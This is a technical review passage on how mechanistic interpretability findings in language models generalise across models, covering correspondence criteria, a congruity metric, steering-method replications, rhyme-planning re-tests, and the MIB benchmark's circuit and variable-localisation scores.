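Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small is one of the model's three Name Mover Heads. GPT-2 medium has a head with the same number, but there is no reason to expect it to copy names. Head numbers are arbitrary because a layer adds its heads' outputs together, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes. The random weights at the start of training partly determine which head develops a given function, so two models with the same design and training data may use different heads for the same purpose. Anyone who claims that a finding holds in other models has to specify what those models are supposed to share.

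### What could count as the same mechanism

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways parts of two models could correspond. The last column of the table applies them to the Name Movers.

| Correspondence | What the models share | A claim that could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | Parts that do the same job | Every model has heads that copy the unrepeated name to the output |
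| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth | These heads are in the last third of every model |
| Developmental | When the parts appear in training | They form after about the same amount of text |
| Relational | How the parts interact with others | S-Inhibition Heads steer them in every model |
| Configurational | A region of the space of weights or activations | Their weights have a similar geometry in every model |

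Of the five criteria, Trott thinks only functional correspondence is strictly necessary, because different systems can do the same thing in different ways. The other four make a claim more specific. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next. In earlier studies, they meet four of the five criteria: they do the same job in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, work with previous-token heads, and tend to be at similar relative depths.

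Trott tested two of the correspondences, position and development, on heads that attend to the token just before the current one. For a sentence of n tokens, he scored each head h by

score(h) = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), for i = 2, …, n

where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that head h pays from token i to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size comes in nine versions trained from different seeds, and he scored the heads at 16 points during training, on sentences from ten English stories.

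High-scoring heads emerged at a very consistent time, after about 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens) in all four model sizes. A single curve fitted to every model's highest score explained 95% of the variance. In larger models, scores rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher values. The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, the heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their positions agreed little between sizes beyond some tendency towards the middle layers.

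Trott also reports that the highest scores over the course of training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and stay high will be strongly correlated. The time of the rise is better evidence. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether they affect the models' predictions, so the study doesn't establish functional correspondence.

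Trott argues that even if automated methods can search for circuits in each new model, researchers will still need a way to describe how the results resemble each other. Most developers release neither models trained from several random seeds nor checkpoints from training, so outsiders can test claims about how models develop during training on only a few model families.

### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

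Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a formal test of whether two models solve a task in the same way. It doesn't require anyone to work out what that way is. Their principle is that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so their algorithm generates a sample:

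1. Take models A and B, and find out which components are outside each one's circuit for the task.
2. Change some of those components to produce altered versions of each model. If the components really don't matter, the altered versions still solve the task in the same way.
3. Draw two versions of A and one of B. Score 1 if the first version of A is at least as close to the other version of A as it is to B, and 0 otherwise. Closeness means how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into the other's.
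4. Do the same with A and B swapped, repeat the whole procedure n times, and add up the scores to get s.

The result, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B solve the task in different ways, each model should always be closest to its own altered versions, so s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If they solve it in the same way, the other model's altered version should be closer about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. Ten repeats give 20 comparisons. If the model's own version is closer in 13 of them, s/n is 1.3 and congruity is 0.7.

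Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose methods they knew. The networks decided whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions, so it also reflected the broader similarity among the sorting solutions.

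They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on IOI. Average congruity was 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, but only 0.13 between families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found that Pythia models of different sizes share a circuit that differs from GPT-2's. There were two unexplained exceptions: Pythia-160M resembled GPT-2 medium more than expected, and Pythia-410M resembled GPT-2 small.

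Models in a family also share training data, a tokenizer and most of their design, which could make their activations similar even if they solved the task differently. The artificial networks didn't share this kind of background, so the test on them can't rule this out. A better test would use two models from one family that are known to solve a task differently. The method also relies on a circuit search to decide which components don't matter, and the circuit found in a model can vary a lot with the data and settings. Researchers therefore still have to find the circuit in the second model, even though the method saves them the work of interpreting it.

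Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate activations to explanations. In simplified form, the lower bound is

distance between explanations ≥ (d − slack) / (L + 1)

Here d is the distance between the two models' activations. The slack allows for differences between the models' outputs and for the mismatch between each layer's activations and the output. L measures how much the activations can change when the circuit changes slightly. If d is much larger than the slack, the explanations must differ. But similar activations imply similar explanations only if each explanation is specific. If very different networks fit an explanation, the upper bound is too large to be useful.

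### A protocol for held-out models

The researcher should choose the held-out models before seeing any results from them, and write down what would count as success. Any model used to select a layer, threshold or steering strength is no longer held out. Closely related models also provide less independent evidence. For example, ten models from two families, half of them fine-tuned versions of the others, provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would.

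It is easier to interpret a change in the result if only one thing about the model has changed.

| What varies | A suitable comparison | What a difference would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | The nine versions of Pythia-160M | The finding depends on chance events in training |
| Size | Gemma-3 with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters | The mechanism appears or changes with scale |
| Instruction tuning | The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B | Later training altered the mechanism |
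| Family | Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B | Something in the data, design or training matters |

The last comparison is the least informative about causes because so much changes at once, but it is still needed to support a claim about language models in general.

Next, the researcher checks that each model can do the task, with a separate score for each type of answer. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. All the models usually chose "a" when it was correct. But the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model recognised more than 80% of the cases that need "an". An overall accuracy score would have hidden this, since "a" was the more common answer. There would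 be little point in studying how the two smallest models choose between the words, since they give the same answer every time.

The researcher then applies the original procedure without retuning it. Layer 20 may be in the middle of one model and near the end of another, so the rule for choosing components should be relative, such as "the layer halfway through" or "the top 5% of heads", and fixed in advance. Token positions also need to be matched across models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied the last word before a line break in three model families. That word is one token before the break in Qwen3 and Llama-3 but two tokens before it in Gemma-3, because Gemma's tokenizer treats the comma differently. A researcher who followed the instruction "patch the token before the line break" would patch the wrong token in Gemma-3.

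The researcher should record this result first, then retune the settings using prompts that are not in the final test. The paper should report both results, because the first shows whether the method works on a new model without retuning, and the second shows whether it can work there at all.

### Published steering methods on up to 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind among the studies discussed here. They took three steering methods that earlier papers had demonstrated on a handful of models and tried them on models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested one method on ten models and the other two on up to 36 models from 14 families.

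The first method, DoLa, is meant to make models more factual. It compares the next-word probabilities at an earlier layer with those at the final layer and favours words whose probability has grown. The original paper tested only the first generation of Llama models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised accuracy on single-answer questions from 26% to 32% in Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia-6.9B. It made no difference in five of the other eight models and lowered accuracy in three, including a drop from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. Each result uses the best settings for that model, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the poor results. On a second test of factuality, DoLa lowered Pythia's accuracy from 51% to 48%.

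Da Silva and colleagues also found that the original study had treated DoLa's raw scores as log-probabilities without normalising them. On a measure of how much probability the model gives to correct answers, Llama 7B scored 0.41 without DoLa and a reported 0.64 with it. Correct scoring lowered the second figure to 0.52, so the error accounted for about half of the published gain.

DoLa assumes that a model's factual knowledge builds up gradually over its layers. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low until they rose sharply at the same layer, so a comparison with earlier layers does little to show which answer is right.

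The other two methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. Suppose a model sees five pairs such as "hot, cold" and then has to give the opposite of "big". A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for this task. The researcher adds it to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples. With a task vector, the researcher instead replaces the activations at one layer with those from a prompt that has examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried both methods on 11 tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

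| Method | At least half | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Retuning more than doubled the share of combinations that reached 90%, so the default settings caused many of the failures. But almost half of the combinations still fell short. The researchers note that the estimate is generous because it takes the best result across eight head counts, eight strengths and every layer, with only 50 test pairs per task. The default results also use the best layer for each model, so they don't fully test the procedure without tuning.

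Some failures contradict the idea behind function vectors, that a small number of heads carry the information about the task. In one version of Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation out of English also needed more heads than the other tasks. Instruction tuning made function vectors work better on average but made task vectors work worse.

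Da Silva and colleagues looked for the reason the methods work in some models and not others. They compared the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary, the type of attention and other design features, but found no clear pattern. They also suspected that a second stage of pre-training might explain the sharp rise in DoLa's case, but in OLMo, the one model with suitable checkpoints, the rise already appeared early in training. They could not run controlled experiments on the training data, so the question remains open.

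### Feature labels across model sizes

A failure can also generalise, as with automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether a feature with a label like "diseases and conditions" responds to the same content in other languages. Serbian is a good test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one to the other without changing the words.

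For each of 300 English sentences, Karne found features that responded to both the sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. He kept the features whose labels described content and counted how often they failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the results for an early and a late layer of Gemma-3-27B.

| Version of the sentence | Missed in layer 16 | Missed in layer 53 |
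| --- | --- | --- |
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Choosing features that respond to English and Russian exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian, but it doesn't favour either Serbian script. In layer 53, features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, and labels from a second language model gave a ratio of 1.36. In the 1- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-3, the order of languages was the same, and the gap between scripts was similar and grew with depth.

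Karne also tested a model from a different family, Llama-3.1-8B, using autoencoders that another group had trained with a different method. This test measured only how much the sets of active features overlapped, not whether the labels held. The overlap was smaller than in Gemma (an average Jaccard index of 0.48 between the two Serbian scripts, compared with 0.73), but the main pattern was the same. In both models, changing the script altered the active features less than changing the language did. The evidence that labels fail more often in less common languages therefore comes only from Gemma, though from three sizes of it.

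Some misses reflect an incomplete label rather than a feature failing to detect a concept in Serbian. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other cases, the feature had responded to English and Russian sentences that did not contain the concept.

### Findings first made in closed models

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which reported the rhyme planning described earlier, used circuit tracing. This method replaces parts of the model with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP's output using a few active features at a time. It produces an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The tools described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders draw these graphs for popular open models.

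In August 2025, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from five organisations, reported on several re-implementations of the method. EleutherAI had written its own library, and Goodfire had built a version for internal use. According to the post, these replications reproduced many of the original findings. In the terms used here, the groups replicated the method, and those findings passed a generalisation test. For example, Hanna and Ameisen write that the circuits for two-step questions in Gemma-2-2B look similar to those in Claude, a far larger model.

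Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to the greater-than task in GPT-2, which other researchers had already explained by other means. It recovered interesting structure with little human guidance, but Goodfire also saw hints that transcoders break the computation down differently. The joint post has a clearer example, from addition. Earlier work found that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, while attribution graphs show features that act like entries in a lookup table. Such a difference could come from the tools even if the models work identically, so a comparison between Claude and an open model should use the same tool on both.

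Rhyme planning has been re-tested the most, and the results appear to conflict. Besides Ma and Rui, and Hanna and Ameisen, two other groups studied it in open models: Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, and Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*.

| Re-test | Open models | What counts as evidence of planning | Result for rhymes |
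| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppressing a feature for the rhyme word early on changes the next word and later ones, and removes the rhyme word | None found |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering at the last word of line one, or at the line break, changes the rhyme and the words leading up to it | Found in all models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Features for the rhyme cause it, and also produce a line that leads up to it | The first part in larger models, little sign of the second |
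| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion parameters | Patching at the line break changes the rhyme | Only in Gemma-3-27B |

Much of the disagreement is about where to intervene. Maar and colleagues chose whichever position and layer had the largest effect, and steering at the last word of the first line worked consistently. But that word determines the rhyme, so changing the activations there will change the model's answer even if the model waits until the end of the second line and then looks back at the word to find a rhyme. Consistent with this, Ma and Rui found that patching at the last word worked in every model, while patching at the line break had almost no effect outside Gemma-3-27B. They saw the same pattern when they steered the largest model of each family instead of patching it, so the choice of method does not explain the difference.

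In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching the line break at layer 33 produced the new rhyme 63% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%, which is wide because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads carried most of the information between the two positions. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, probes could also read the coming rhyme at the line break, but patching showed that the models did not use it there. The smaller Gemma-3 models did not use it either, so this family would be a good test for Sun and Toneva's method.

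Maar and colleagues have separate evidence that the words before the rhyme help to set it up. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to complete the rest. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Planning could explain this, but so could the topic. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, for which "light" is a natural ending whether or not the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen controlled for the topic better by steering the model towards a new rhyme. The second line changed, but its new wording made the new rhyme no more likely than the original wording did.

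The re-tests support a narrower claim than "language models plan their rhymes". Many open models hold information about the rhyme before they need it, but only one of those Ma and Rui tested clearly used it at the line break, as Claude did. Jacopin likewise found that steering at the line break failed in four smaller models.

### Reading a failure

When a finding fails in a new model, the original claim may be false, the new model may be too weak for the task, the settings may be wrong, or the model may use a different mechanism. Checking these in that order makes sense because each check is hard to interpret without the previous one.

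| Explanation | Check | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False original claim | Repeat the test on the original model, with new prompts and independent scoring | The effect shrinks or disappears there too |
| Weak model | Measure performance on the task for each type of answer | The new model can't do the task reliably |
| Wrong settings | Retune on some prompts and test on others | The effect returns on the new prompts |
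| Different mechanism | Intervene elsewhere in the new model | Another part has the effect that the original part lacks |

More than one explanation can apply to the same method. DoLa's original results were partly a scoring artefact, and the real gain that remained in Llama 7B did not extend to most other models.

A weak model may also contain the right mechanism in an undeveloped form. In Hanna and Ameisen's study, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often failed to produce "an" before "accountant". When the researchers multiplied the features for the upcoming word by five, these models got many more of the cases right, while multiplying random features did not help. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the features.

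Average results can mislead in a similar way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which steering vectors helped on average but had no effect or the opposite effect on many individual prompts. An average effect near zero could mean that the vector does nothing in the new model, or that it helps on half the prompts and harms on the other half. Plotting the effect for each prompt shows which is true.

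A different mechanism is the most interesting explanation for a failed replication, and it needs the most evidence. Ma and Rui's study provides the right kind. The patch that failed at the line break in Qwen3 and Llama-3 worked at the last word, which shows that the method works in those models and that the information takes another route. Nainani and colleagues have a weaker form of the same control. Using their criteria, they found no planning in Gemma-2-2B's rhyme but did find it when the model wrote code. In one program that sorts pairs by their second element, suppressing a feature for the coming "1" made the model close the bracket early, without writing the "1". Their criteria can therefore detect planning in this model, though they might still miss the kind that rhyming would need.

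Without such a control, a failure that survives retuning is unexplained. Many of the function vector failures in Da Silva and colleagues' study are of this kind. The models could do the tasks from five examples, and the researchers searched widely for better settings, but nobody has yet shown what those models do instead.

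## Comparing methods in a shared task

A paper that introduces a method usually also compares it with older ones. Its authors choose the models, prompts and metric, and they have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than the others. Two such papers can each report that their method finds the best IOI circuit, and both can be right about the comparison they ran. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, each published code base has its own fixed ablation procedure, and changing the procedure can reverse the ranking of the methods.

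In a shared task, the organisers make these choices once for everyone. All entrants use the same models and prompts, and every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual. Otherwise, one team might use three-name prompts as counterfactuals for IOI while another swaps the names, and they would find different heads for that reason alone. A private test set keeps entrants from tuning on the prompts that decide their rank. The organisers also score all entries with the same program, so averaging and dividing happen in the same order for every entry.

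### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, provides all of this for two problems. Its circuit localisation track compares methods for finding which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and its causal variable localisation track does the same for finding where in an activation the model stores a piece of information, such as the carried 1 in a sum. Both tracks use the following tasks.

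| Task | What the model has to do | Training prompts | Private test prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | Give the name that occurs only once | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to two digits | 34,400 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | Subtract one such number from another | 17,400 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | Read that a box is brown, then pick "brown" from four colours | 110 | 50 |
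| ARC (Easy) | Answer school science questions | 2,251 | 1,188 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Answer harder science questions | 1,119 | 586 |

The second track adds RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The private IOI prompts contain names and objects that aren't in the public data, so a method can't do well by memorising which connections matter for "Mary".

MIB uses four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. It uses a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

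In the original results, the best circuits came from attribution methods, which include EAP-IG, and from mask optimisation, which learns which connections to keep. In the second track, methods that learn from labelled examples did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons (the individual numbers in the activation). Mueller and colleagues saw the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field.

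### Two scores for a circuit

MIB measures the faithfulness of circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, because a method that finds a good large circuit may find a poor small one. It then summarises the results in two ways. If C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections and f is its faithfulness, then

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. In practice, the scoring program approximates both areas with a sum over the measured sizes.

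Suppose there are only two circuit sizes, weighted equally, and a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at one and 1.5 at the other. The method's CPR is (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.0, the same as if it had scored 1.0 at both sizes and matched the full model. Its CMD is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5, because each circuit is 0.5 away from the full model, whereas a method that scored 1.0 at both sizes would have a CMD of 0. A method that scored 2.0 at both sizes would have a much higher CPR of 2.0, but its CMD of 1.0 would be no better than an empty circuit's.

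Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes. A circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Movers could do IOI better than GPT-2 small, which would raise both its CPR and its CMD.

Large circuits dominate both scores. The interval from 20% to 50% of the connections is 100 times as wide as the one from 0.2% to 0.5%, so it carries about 100 times the weight, although researchers usually want small circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes averaging over a logarithmic scale of sizes and counting any value above 1 as 1. The paper compares two sets of circuits for subject-verb agreement in a Qwen3 model. The first works from the smallest sizes, while the second recovers nothing until it includes about 1% of the model and then overshoots,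 so anyone looking for a small circuit would surely prefer the first. The second set still scores better on CPR (1.01 to 0.94) and very slightly better on CMD (0.05 to 0.06, where lower is better), but worse on the logarithmic score (0.59 to 0.76).

### The 2025 entries

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a public competition based on MIB. For the circuit track, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) required one folder for each combination of model and task. Each folder held either a score for every component, which the organisers used to extract circuits of all nine sizes, or nine files, each listing the components of one circuit. Entrants could skip some tasks and models and submit twice a week. The call came out in mid-May, and results were due on 1 August.

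Four teams entered ten methods. Three teams, with eight methods between them, worked on circuits.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that combined existing methods, on the theory that each has its own biases. Their parallel ensemble scores every connection with EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, then averages the three scores. They also tried taking the maximum, which roughly keeps a connection if any method scores it highly, and the minimum, which keeps it only if all methods do, but the plain average worked best.

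Mondorf and colleagues' sequential ensemble uses the output of a fast method, EAP-IG, as the starting point for a slower one, edge pruning. Edge pruning gives each connection a value between 0 (replace its activation) and 1 (keep it), and trains all the values together. The team set the initial values according to the EAP-IG scores and trained them for 1,000 steps. The trained values don't show whether a connection helps or hurts the right answer, so the team then recovered the sign from either EAP-IG or the gradient. A hybrid entry averaged the result with the three scores from the parallel ensemble.

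Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and improved how connections are selected. Some connections score positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so they recomputed the scores on bootstrap samples and dropped the connections whose sign kept changing. For example, a connection that scored +0.4, +0.3 and +0.5 on three samples would stay, while one that scored +0.9, −0.6 and +0.7 would be dropped, even though its average of 0.33 is not much lower than the first connection's 0.4. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest with the largest absolute scores. Finally, they used integer linear programming to optimise the circuit as a whole, instead of the usual greedy approach of adding connections one at a time.

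Brunello and colleagues scored entire paths from the input to the output. Patching one connection changes every path through it, but their method alters the signals so that only one path loses its effect.

### Why the winner depended on the score

The table compares some of the entries with existing methods. Each cell gives CMD first and CPR second.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 |
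| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random circuits | 0.75 / – | 0.72 / – | 0.73 / – | 0.74 / – |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 1.00 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.14 / 1.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 | – |
| Edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 | 0.45 / 1.22 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 / 2.24 | 0.57 / 0.35 | – / 0.45 | – |

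The hybrid ensemble had the highest CPR on all three combinations for which it was entered. On CMD, edge selection was slightly better for IOI and the hybrid was better for multiple choice. Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner.

EAP-IG's CPR of 1.85 and CMD of 0.03 on the same task must describe different circuits made from the same scores. If a single set of circuits had an average faithfulness of 1.85, its average distance from 1 would be at least 0.85, not 0.03. Ranking by signed score produces circuits that overshoot the model (faithfulness above 1), while ranking by absolute value produces circuits that match it.

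Two methods failed badly when applied to another model or task. Path scoring tied for the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but got 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, not much better than random circuits. (Arad and colleagues list its third CMD, 0.54, under arithmetic in Llama-3.1 but the matching CPR under multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, so one of these is presumably misplaced.) Edge selection was within 0.01 of the best CMD on seven of the nine combinations it entered, but on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 it got 0.45, whereas plain EAP got 0.09. The small dataset can't fully explain this, because edge selection got 0.07 on the same task in Gemma-2. Its CPR in Llama-3.1 was better than EAP's or EAP-IG's, so a paper that reported only CPR would have presented this result as a success.

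Exact patching did not always score highest. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, it had a CPR of 1.21, compared with 1.63 for EAP-IG, which only approximates exact patching. Exact scores measure the effect of changing one connection while everything else stays intact. They can miss the effect of changing many connections together, as with the Name Movers and their backups, so adding them up may not give the best circuit.

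The gains over the existing methods are also less certain than they appear in the table. Mondorf and colleagues report separate EAP-IG scores for the public and private test sets, and the scores that Arad and colleagues print for the private set are the same as the public ones. For the three combinations in the first columns, Mondorf and colleagues' private-set scores for EAP-IG are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 on CMD and 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15 on CPR. If these are correct, edge selection did not beat EAP-IG on either CMD or CPR for any of the three, and the hybrid's advantage was almost entirely in CPR. Mondorf and colleagues also report that they could not precisely reproduce the published baselines on the public set, even though the data, counterfactuals and code were available.

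### Later results on MIB

The leaderboard stayed open after the workshop, and researchers also use the public data to compare new methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested relevance patching (RelP) on five tasks in Llama-3.1. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. The paper took the other methods' scores from the original MIB study. Reusing scores this way saves a lot of computation and is one of the main reasons to use a benchmark. But the paper reports only the best of several versions of RelP, which gives RelP an advantage over methods that were tried only once.

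*Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) reported that MAttr, a method that learns its scores by training, beat the runner-up on the circuit track by 46% to 343%, depending on the model and task. These figures are increases, so they presumably refer to CPR.

A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's released circuits with those of their own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's public test set. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. JuntaLearner did much better on CMD, where lower is better. Its average CMD over twelve combinations of model and task was about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for MAttr and 1 for an empty circuit. MAttr also did better on the logarithmic score, because its faithfulness rose earlier as the circuits grew. Since the three scores disagree, a reader who knew only one of them could be misled about which method is better.

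JuntaLearner patches groups of heads together during training, so it can detect a Name Mover's importance even if a backup would normally hide it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose two further measures, kill and net. Kill is the share of performance that disappears when the circuit is removed. Net is kill minus the average damage to other tasks, much like Li and Subramani's specificity gap. JuntaLearner beat MAttr on both.

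Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the split to what each method patches during training. MAttr patches everything outside the circuit, as researchers do to measure faithfulness, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, as they do to measure kill. Each method did well on the measure closest to its training objective, so a benchmark with a single score would favour whichever method trains on that score.

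### Finding a variable in the activations

In the second track, researchers start with a hypothesis about how the model solves a task and look for one of the steps inside the model. In 17 + 25, for example, the units add up to 12, so a person writes 2 and carries 1. If the model also represents the carried 1 somewhere, researchers should be able to change it to 0 without changing anything else, and the model should then answer 32 instead of 42.

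An entrant supplies a featurizer, its inverse, and a list of the features that are supposed to hold the variable. The organisers then run the following test:

1. Run the model on 17 + 25 and on a counterfactual with no carry, such as 11 + 22.
2. Use the featurizer to convert the chosen activation from each run into features.
3. Replace the listed features from 17 + 25 with those from 11 + 22, and leave the rest alone.
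4. Convert the result back into an activation and let the model finish.
5. Count a success if the answer is 32.

The score is the percentage of prompt pairs that succeed. The table shows the results for RAVEL in Llama-3.1, averaged over the layers that the organisers tested.

| Features | Continent | Country | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
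| Selected raw neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Entry with a simple non-linear step | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| Entry with an extra small network | 83 | 70 | 72 |

DAS, the strongest existing method, learns a rotation of the activation space, so a variable can lie along any set of directions and doesn't have to line up with single neurons.

The comparison between sparse autoencoder features and raw neurons is probably MIB's best-known result. In the tables of Arad and colleagues, raw neurons had the higher average on all twelve combinations of variable and model. At each method's best layer, the autoencoder features were ahead on three of the twelve, each time by one point. This is disappointing for a method meant to find better units than neurons. But the result applies only to these autoencoders and variables, and an autoencoder could still be useful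 for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label.

Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered this track. Both entries extend DAS by mixing the features non-linearly during training. One passes them through tanh, which squeezes large values, and the other adds a small neural network. The simpler entry raised the score for continents from 75 to 84, with similar gains for countries and languages. Arad and colleagues describe the gains as significant across tasks and models, but on the carried 1, the simpler entry scored 53 and DAS scored 54, and on multiple choice the improvements over DAS were at most four points. The team did not submit RAVEL results for Gemma-2, so most of the evidence for a large gain comes from one dataset and one model.

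Sutter and colleagues (2025) object to non-linear featurizers in general, arguing that they are flexible enough to find potentially any variable, including one that the model doesn't use. The featurizer may then do the computation itself and pass the result to the model. Arad and colleagues compare this to a powerful probe that memorises its labels, and call for more validation before anyone treats the features as the model's own.

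Two points count in favour of these entries. Hirlimann and colleagues used the extra network only in training and removed it for the test. The simple version also did about as well as the more flexible one, which you would not expect if flexibility explained the results. Neither point settles the matter, but training the same featurizers on a model with random layers, as researchers do with probes, would be a direct check.

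### How much the rankings can support

Only four teams took part, and most of them covered little of the benchmark. The circuit results list five submitted methods and eleven combinations of model and task, but only 21 of the 55 cells have a score. The three ensembles and path scoring have three scores each. We can't tell whether the hybrid ensemble would have failed on Llama-3.1 as edge selection did, because nobody ran it on that model. Arad and colleagues warn against taking a missing score as a sign that a method needs a lot of compute, since the team may have lacked GPUs before the deadline.

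They also did not measure how much computation each method needs, so a method that takes minutes counts the same as one that takes days. In tests by Vaidyanathan and colleagues on Llama-3.1, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes on its slowest task, while exact patching of every attention head took 97 minutes. On the smaller models, exact patching was faster by a factor of 2 to 8.

Some of the differences may be noise. The private set for multiple choice has only 50 questions and the results have no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether a CMD of 0.04 is meaningfully different from one of 0.08. With two submissions a week from mid-May to August, a team could also have seen about 22 private scores, and a team that tries enough versions will eventually find one that happens to suit those 50 questions. A private test set slows this kind of overfitting but doesn't prevent it.

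The tasks are also familiar, since researchers developed much of the current toolkit on IOI. The private prompts change the names and objects but not the task. MIB therefore tests generalisation to new prompts, but it tests generalisation to new tasks only for methods whose developers had not already worked on those tasks.

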